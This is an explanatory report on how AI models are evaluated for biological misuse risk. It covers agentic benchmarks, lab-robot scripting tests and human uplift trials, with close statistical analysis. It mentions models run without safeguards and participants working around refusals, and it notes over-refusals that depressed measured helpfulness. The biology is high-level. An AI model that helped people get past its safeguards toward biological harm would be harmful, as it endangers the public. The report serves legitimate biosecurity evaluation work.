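In an agentic test, the model works towards a goal and has to correct its own mistakes, whereas a question-and-answer test ends when the model replies. These agentic tests combine biology with software engineering, which current models are good at.

SecureBio's ReproBAIT tests whether an agent can rebuild a published biological AI model from the scientific papers that describe it. The score is the copy's performance as a percentage of the original's published performance. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82%. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so some of its copies outperformed the originals.

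ReproBAIT helps fill the gap in testing that Righetti and colleagues noticed in April 2026. The results support their view that the engineering is getting easier, but do not settle whether a lack of data will hold people back, because an agent that follows a published paper is repeating work for which suitable data already exist. Reproducing published work also requires less originality than inventing a new tool.

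Another SecureBio test, ABLE, measures how well agents use existing biological models. It has nine tasks along a protein-design workflow, from planning and finding known structures to generating new sequences and checking the designs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the planning steps, but it matched or beat every other model on each task it attempted.

General models can now do some protein design directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models had designed protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. For five different targets, laboratory tests found evidence that proteins designed to attach to the target did so. Sandbrink's 2023 division between language models and specialised biological models now looks less clear.

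SecureBio's staff also examine models through long conversations, which can expose weaknesses that a fixed test misses. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours examining GPT-5.5 this way. When they described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished. The staff who examined GPT-5.6 Sol were impressed by its work as an agent but found that it still needed human input because its judgement and sense of perspective were limited.

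### Programming laboratory robots

A liquid-handling robot measures and mixes small volumes of liquid according to a script. Writing the script requires knowledge of both laboratory work and programming. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write code that would make a robot join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The agents could search the web and try out their code in the manufacturer's simulator. A program then checked whether the volumes, equipment and steps were right.

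Nine experts attempted the same task without AI. Each had a doctorate in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours, and their average score was 0.20 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each got full marks in all ten of their attempts, and all eight models in the study scored higher than the median expert.

Much of the difference comes from programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that the biologists fell furthest behind in coding, and that their motivation and skill varied. They received $200 for each task they finished, a weaker incentive than a determined attacker would have. A biologist working with a professional programmer would have been a stronger comparison. The models' advantage still matters, because many biologists who want to use such a robot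 have no programmer to help them.

Liu and colleagues also ran scripts from o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model, on a real robot. Chan and colleagues describe this experiment in their review. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, the locations of the liquids, and webcam pictures of the robot's work surface. The first scripts often failed to run, usually because the model had misnamed a piece of equipment. When the assistant pasted in the error message, the model consistently fixed the fault on the next try. The robot assembled the DNA in all three runs, and sequencing confirmed the results.

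The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always check its work when left alone in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant kept trying the script until it ran. Other conditions were favourable too, because the kit came from a supplier, with DNA included to confirm that it works, and people handled everything outside the robot. Three successes in three runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at which all three runs would succeed about 5% of the time (0.37^3 ≈ 0.05).

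### Improving and planning laboratory work

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported an attempt to use a model to improve a laboratory procedure, whereas the robot experiment tested whether a model could carry out a known one. GPT-5 suggested changes to a molecular cloning protocol, people did the laboratory work, and the protocol's efficiency rose 79-fold. OpenAI developed the test with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025).

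Here the evidence that the model was right came from the experiment itself, rather than from an answer key that might contain errors. The 79-fold gain is harder to interpret because it depends on how inefficient the protocol was to begin with, and a laboratory that already gets enough copies of its DNA would benefit little from more. Cloning also gives quick, countable results, which makes it easier to improve by trial and error than work where each attempt takes months.

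OpenAI has since trained models specifically for this kind of research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented the first in April, for biology and drug discovery. The company offers the series only to organisations it has approved. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with further training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* safety report, it matches or beats GPT-5.5 on all but one of the company's tests of biological risk, although OpenAI did not specifically train it on virology. Training a model for beneficial biology may therefore also raise its dual-use abilities.

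GPT-Rosalind-6 followed in October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) separates tests of beneficial abilities, including medicinal chemistry and genomics, from tests relevant to misuse. The misuse tests include the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a set of virology troubleshooting questions, and several tasks that require the model to predict how proteins or viruses will behave. These prediction tasks are one response to benchmark saturation, since a model cannot complete them by reciting a known protocol.

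*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by the firm Sequitur Research that covered a whole project rather than single tasks. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. This required the model to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without human guidance once a run had begun.

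Such a simulation can show whether a model loses track of a long project or fails to notice that a step has gone wrong. Its realism is limited because simulated samples can fail only in ways the designers thought of, while real ones also fail for unexpected reasons. Sequitur also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few lone attackers would have. OpenAI treats the test as exploratory and has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

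### Physics and mathematics

Models have improved at least as much in subjects without laboratory work. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues published *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics that had not appeared in print. Each has a definite answer, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes were in the human solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

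These results make it unlikely that the gains in biology come mainly from training on biology. If much of the improvement comes from better general reasoning, a developer cannot prevent dual-use gains just by leaving virology out of the training data, although this might still keep the model from learning particular facts.

The results do not show that AI will make similar progress in biology. A physics calculation contains everything needed to solve it, and a mathematical proof can be checked immediately. A biologist often needs a fact about a living system that nobody has measured, and reasoning alone will not produce it. According to Axios, AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics and physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

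### What a benchmark score cannot show

A model may score well on a test from memory rather than skill if its training data include the questions or their answers. This problem, called contamination, is hard to rule out for any test that has been public for long. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems partly to reduce this risk, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes its molecular biology, human pathogen and World-Class Biology tests as non-public. However, outsiders cannot check the quality of questions that are kept private.

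Contamination is not an obvious explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results on SecureBio's tests. The model improved on the VCT, the best-known of the tests, and got worse on two of the private ones, which could suggest contamination. But it also improved on the private human pathogen test and on the second version of the VCT.

Even a clean test becomes less informative when models saturate it. Once a model outscores every expert, as GPT-5.5 did on the VCT, a further rise in its score is little help in judging how much more dangerous it has become. The answer key also becomes less trustworthy. SecureBio noticed in 2025 that models consistently disagreed with the key on a few VCT questions, and experts may not be able to tell which answer is right. If the key were wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, and a model could score higher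 only by repeating the experts' mistakes.

Benchmarks also remove much of the difficulty of laboratory work before the model receives the problem. In the VCT, someone has already noticed that an experiment failed and chosen the relevant details, and more than two-thirds of the questions include an image. Beginners may do none of this, and many novices in the laboratory trial that METR describes never showed the model an image.

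OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, argues that tests built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because scientists choose their clearest images for publication. OpenAI's new benchmark, BioBasicsBench, instead uses raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This is closer to real work, but the model is still interpreting experiments that someone else carried out.

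An average score gives little idea of what happens when someone in a lab acts on a model's wrong answer. An experienced virologist might recognise bad advice immediately, but a novice might follow it for weeks and then describe the resulting failure to the model in a way that hides the cause.

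## Do models help untrained people with biology problems on a computer?

In 2024, two uplift trials of written biology tasks found no statistically significant benefit from access to a model. Trials in 2025 and 2026, with better models, found large benefits, although people who had the models still got most of the hardest questions wrong.

### Two trials from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND red-team study, in which researchers played the part of attackers. RAND divided them into 12 teams of three and assigned each team to one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed models from 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

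Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. This penalises a plan that is weak in either area. One team got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37, while an ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

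Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. The experts did not consider any plan satisfactory. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap in average scores at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But with only 12 teams, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

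Refusals also made the models less helpful. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its claims.

Most of the teams had some experience in biology. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different backgrounds, all with a model. Two of them knew very little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third team knew language models well but not biology, and it came first. It did well in biology mainly by reading published research carefully. Its score may be inflated, because fewer experts graded its plan and those experts skipped the joint discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

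OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial in which people worked alone. It included 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and outside specialists graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students.

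Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so a study that makes 25 comparisons needs a p-value below 0.002. This guards against flukes but makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024), reviewing both trials for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. OpenAI also points out that in safety testing, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

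The experts and the students used different models, so the results are not good evidence that experts gain more than students. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The students were also not beginners. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated than OpenAI had expected.

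Both trials also relied on experts' grades for written work, which can reflect how someone writes as well as what they know. OpenAI found that people with GPT-4 gave longer, more detailed answers, and suggests that people who searched the web may not have written down everything they found. Walsh notes that OpenAI's scoring gave someone who missed an early step no credit for later steps they had right, so they could score about the same as someone who had found nothing useful.

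### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported in March 2025 that the company's latest model had helped novices somewhat in a planning trial. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

Two months later, Anthropic published clearer results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, in groups of 8 to 10. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Refusals therefore could not make the models look less capable, as they may have in 2024. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

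The control group scored an average of 25%, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. All participants still made critical errors, so a 63% score does not mean a plan had a 63% chance of working. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group, but describes written trials as imperfect proxies for a real attempt.

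The grading scheme had a large effect on the ratios. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a summary of that model's launch, gives its uplift as about 2.1, an apparent gain of about 110% over the control group. When Deloitte updated its scheme, the uplift fell to 1.53, an apparent gain of 53%.

Anthropic had also decided that a ratio of 5 or more would indicate significant additional risk. With a control group at 25%, the ratio could not exceed 4.

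Few developers were running human uplift trials in mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and credited only Anthropic with running one. OpenAI's GPT-4 study was about a year and a half old by then.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight task sets

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published by Zhang, Knight and colleagues in February 2026, is the broadest trial of novices so far. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio or Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments.

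Ten of the participants had degrees mostly in the humanities and social sciences, in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered biology questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet, so each person's work with models can be compared with their own work without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did the long coding and planning tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

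People in the model condition could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was released partway through the study. Unlike participants in the earlier trials, they could compare different models' answers. People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

Developers and SecureBio also use six of the eight task sets to test models: the VCT, LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, World-Class Biology, and the tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. The seventh was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, and the eighth was Long-Form Virology, a planning task in six parts. Participants had up to an hour and a half for each multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology.

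Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall than the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. After statistical adjustment, the control group got about 5% of answers right, which is odds of 0.053 (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the reported figure of just over 17%. Novices with models were therefore right about three and a half times as often as the control group, but still got more than 80% of answers wrong.

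Results varied widely from task to task:

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points |
| Human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points |
| One ABC-Bench coding task | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |

More time would probably not have closed the gap. Participants recorded their best answer so far every half hour. Scores in the model condition rose over time on most task sets, while scores in the control condition hardly changed.

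Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the most important scientific paper at the start, so participants had to interpret a source rather than find one. If so, much of the models' value lay in finding and selecting information. The trial's analysis of participants' notes suggests a different explanation, because people with models corrected major errors more often but did about the same amount of independent research. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. The estimate for error correction is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 67 percentage points.

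Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% on the VCT, against 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on human pathogens, against 31.0%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the results don't show that novices with models would outscore experts given the same amount of time.

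The sample was also small, since all the results on the six sets of questions come from the same ten participants. Each person worked in both conditions, so differences in ability between them are unlikely to explain the gains, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general. Some had evaluated or prompted language models before, so the typical beginner might get less out of a model than they did.

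### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the task sets where a comparison was possible, the best model working alone outscored novices who had help from models. In molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%.

Participants did not know which answers to trust. About 83% of those with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers. Checking helps only if the person can recognise a mistake. If a model gets 49% of questions right, and its user replaces a random half of its answers with answers that are right 5% of the time, the user will score 27% (0.5 × 49% + 0.5 × 5%), which is close to what the novices scored in molecular biology. People can also lose points in other ways, such as by choosing a weaker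 model or leaving out part of the question. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. They may have gained from combining several models with web searches. But a few participants found some of the questions online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on that test early. The test also had only 18 questions. On Long-Form Virology, the novices beat the models' average, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and refusals were scored as zero.

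The gap between novices and models is a problem of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its full ability. In the trials, OpenAI trained its participants to use language models, RAND gave its teams a two-page introduction, and Anthropic offered no specific guidance on using the tools. A model's score on its own is a better guide than the novices' scores to what a practised user could achieve on the same questions. Deferring to the model would work less well in a real project, where users have to describe the problem themselves.

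### From test answers to risk

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are increasing the number of people who could use biological expertise and try to misuse it. They add that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The trial is good evidence that more people can now get correct answers to hard biology questions, but it is less certain how much closer this brings anyone to causing harm.

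Experts had already worked out the answer to every task in the trial. Someone pursuing their own project would have no answer key, and the participants were poor judges of their own work, although models helped somewhat. When people with models said they were 100% confident, their answers were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control group.

Errors also compound across steps, as in Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain. A person with a 5% success rate would get five independent answers right about once in 3.2 million attempts (0.05^5), and a person with a 17% success rate about once in 7,000 (0.17^5). These figures are not a forecast, because real projects may involve easier questions and allow second tries. They do show how the same trial can support both alarm, because the chance rises more than 400-fold, and reassurance, because it is still tiny.

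The coding results are more direct evidence than the multiple-choice scores, because a working program is ready to use, while a correct answer about a failed experiment is only advice. Models raised the average score on one of the three ABC-Bench coding tasks by 61 points, but nobody in either group scored any points on another. The participants could already program, so the gains may not extend to people who cannot.

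The participants' motives also differed from an attacker's. Scale AI paid them $28 or $50 an hour regardless of how well they did, and they could stop when they were no longer making progress. Someone determined to cause harm might work for months and learn to use models much better. Such a person might also search the internet harder than the control group did, which would leave less for a model to add. So it is unclear whether a trial with more motivated people would find more uplift or less.

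These trials also did not require anyone to handle living material, so they did not test the practical skill that *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* identifies as one of the main barriers for novices. Active Site's laboratory trial did test that skill, and models from about the same period had no significant effect on completion of the core tasks.

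## Do models help untrained people in a real laboratory?

In the largest public trial of this question, novices with access to mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete a set of core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The novices with models did get further into most of the tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the success rate. A later analysis traced many of the failures to wrong advice from the models, and models released in 2026 no longer make some of those mistakes.

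### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a US research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so the group probably knew more biology than the general public.

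The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to have access to the internet alone and 77 to have access to the internet and language models. Each person worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were pipetting (measuring out small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues treat cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used low-risk materials, and the virus was a harmless one that cannot multiply by itself.

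Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and learn to use unfamiliar equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

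The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended.

To guard against bias, Active Site pre-registered the trial, recording the main outcome and the planned comparison before participants started. Two couriers collected the finished samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had used a model. The researchers lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial had ended, but before they learned which results belonged to which group. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

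### What the trial found

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Nine people therefore finished the core tasks, although some secondary accounts state that nobody did.

| Task | Internet only | With models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
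| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. If models had no effect on any of five independent tasks, at least one would have a P-value of 0.059 or less about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.941^5 ≈ 0.26).

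More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or a model. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used the same kind of judgement, whether cells look happy, as an example of tacit knowledge. Keeping ordinary cells alive in a well-equipped laboratory is much easier than weapons work, but the result weakens the claim that beginners can't learn such skills without personal instruction.

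People with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them the model group had a higher completion rate. This count overstates the evidence because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps. A separate analysis used the furthest step each person reached, which avoids this double counting. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

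The researchers also fitted a Bayesian statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The estimated probability that language models help at all is about 86%, and the same method can give the probability that uplift exceeds any level a developer chooses. The researchers decided on this analysis after they had seen how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

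Gains multiply across a chain of tasks, so making each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed would nearly triple the chance of completing all three (1.42^3 ≈ 2.9). There is little sign of this in the trial. The same analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core tasks, and that estimate is just as uncertain.

### How much the main result can rule out

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected, if it was real. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer did, which left very few successes to compare.

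Suppose that models had really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be:

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.048

The standard error of the difference is 4.8 percentage points. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.645 standard errors, or 7.9 points. If the success rate doubled, the true difference would be only 6.6 points, so the trial would have detected it only about 40% of the time. This estimate uses a normal approximation, which overstates the chance of detection when successes are so rare. With the exact test the researchers used, the chance falls to about 29%.

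Five people in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded without models, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models (16.9%) would have had to succeed for the benefit to be significant on the exact test. That is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. By the same normal approximation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

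The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference on the core tasks runs from a 9.9-point loss to a 6.9-point gain. A doubling falls just inside this range, but the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for is far outside it.

Outside forecasters had also expected a larger benefit. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecasts were that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The 15-point gain implied by the overall medians is outside the trial's confidence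 interval for the difference, but the implied ratio (27 ÷ 12 = 2.25) is within the interval for the ratio, which extends to 2.62.

Much of the surprise therefore came from how hard the work is for novices, whatever help they have. The few who succeeded tended to succeed at more than one task. In the internet group, nine people completed virus production and 14 completed cloning. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect fewer than two people to complete both, but five did. Using average success rates in Sandberg and Nelson's formula would hide this pattern.

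### Why the models did not help more

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to explain in text.

Using the models seems to have lowered participants' opinion of them. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work.

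People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. But the estimate is imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better than the amount of model use did.

The models were much weaker at cloning than at cell culture. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but cloning also required analysing DNA sequences and recommending the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but took about as long to submit a correct one.

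In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND examined these mistakes in more detail, using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Their analysis gives a different account of where people failed than the original study did. Sixty people in the model group had requested materials for cloning, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

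The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. These 31 people made mistakes in planning, which they could have done entirely on a computer. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the physical lab work could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

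If a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed cloning instead of 12. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the counts show that a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle, and planning mistakes are easier for a model developer to fix than a beginner's technique. The counts cover only the group with models, so they do not show whether people without models planned any better.

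According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. The 2026 models also handle poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask, much better than the 2025 models did. Better models could therefore help novices more even if novices get no better at using them.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The other published trial was much smaller. In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience each had two attempts at a three-day task that required getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1.

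On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had done so. Chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time, so the results are compatible with a large benefit or none.

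Another weakness of the comparison is that experts helped people in both groups when they were stuck. This kept participants moving through the task and made them easier to observe, but it probably raised the success rate and made the difference between the groups harder to detect.

The observations may be more valuable than the scores. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found talking with it distracting and generally went back to written instructions. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the mistakes about equipment, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

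The Los Alamos researchers concluded that such trials should focus on how models help or mislead people, and that formal significance tests make little sense when participants and settings vary so much. A detailed record of mistakes can explain a result, as the analysis of Active Site's notebooks did. But it can't replace a large enough comparison group, because a model that visibly confuses people might still help them on balance.

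The pilot also shows how hard it is to choose a suitable task. The Los Alamos researchers judged theirs too easy because most of the control group completed it, leaving little room for a model to improve the result. They recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's core tasks were nearly that hard, and nearly everyone with a model failed them too. A task of medium difficulty would be better for detecting moderate effects. By the approximation used above, a trial of Active Site's size would detect a rise in the success rate from 25% to 50% about 95% of the time.

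### What follows for the risk from current models

Active Site's trial supports the view that benchmarks exaggerate the danger of models from mid-2025. Models from that period beat most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test and gave novices large gains in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, but they made no clear difference to the core laboratory tasks in the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because experts write the benchmark questions, while novices have to write their own. However, the trial's results are also consistent with a doubling of the success rate.

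The trial's conditions could have made participants perform better or worse than an attacker would. The trial was easier in some ways than a real project because Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. But a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work, study outside the laboratory and ask other people for advice. These differences would affect the overall chance of success, but it is less clear whether a model would add more or less to that chance outside the trial.

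The age of the models is a stronger reason to treat the trial as weak evidence about what novices could do with a current model. Since the trial, models have improved considerably on the Virology Capabilities Test, and agents have become much better at working with DNA sequences and biological software. Both improvements are in skills close to those that Rodriguez and colleagues found lacking in the 2025 models.

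Current models still have weaknesses that matter in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, took 20 points at which a real laboratory had to decide what to do next and gave AI agents the records it had at the time. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice is unlikely to know what hint to give. The low scores may exaggerate the weakness, since an agent can make a reasonable choice that differs from the laboratory's. The decisions also came from original research in drug discovery and genomics, which requires more judgement than following an established method.

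Only a new trial could show the net effect of these strengths and weaknesses on a novice who relies on a current model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. Active Site has committed to repeating its study.

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a repeat of the trial to produce similar results. After seeing the original results, their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. They made these forecasts before the SecureBio and RAND analysis showed how many failures began with bad advice, so 7% may be too low.

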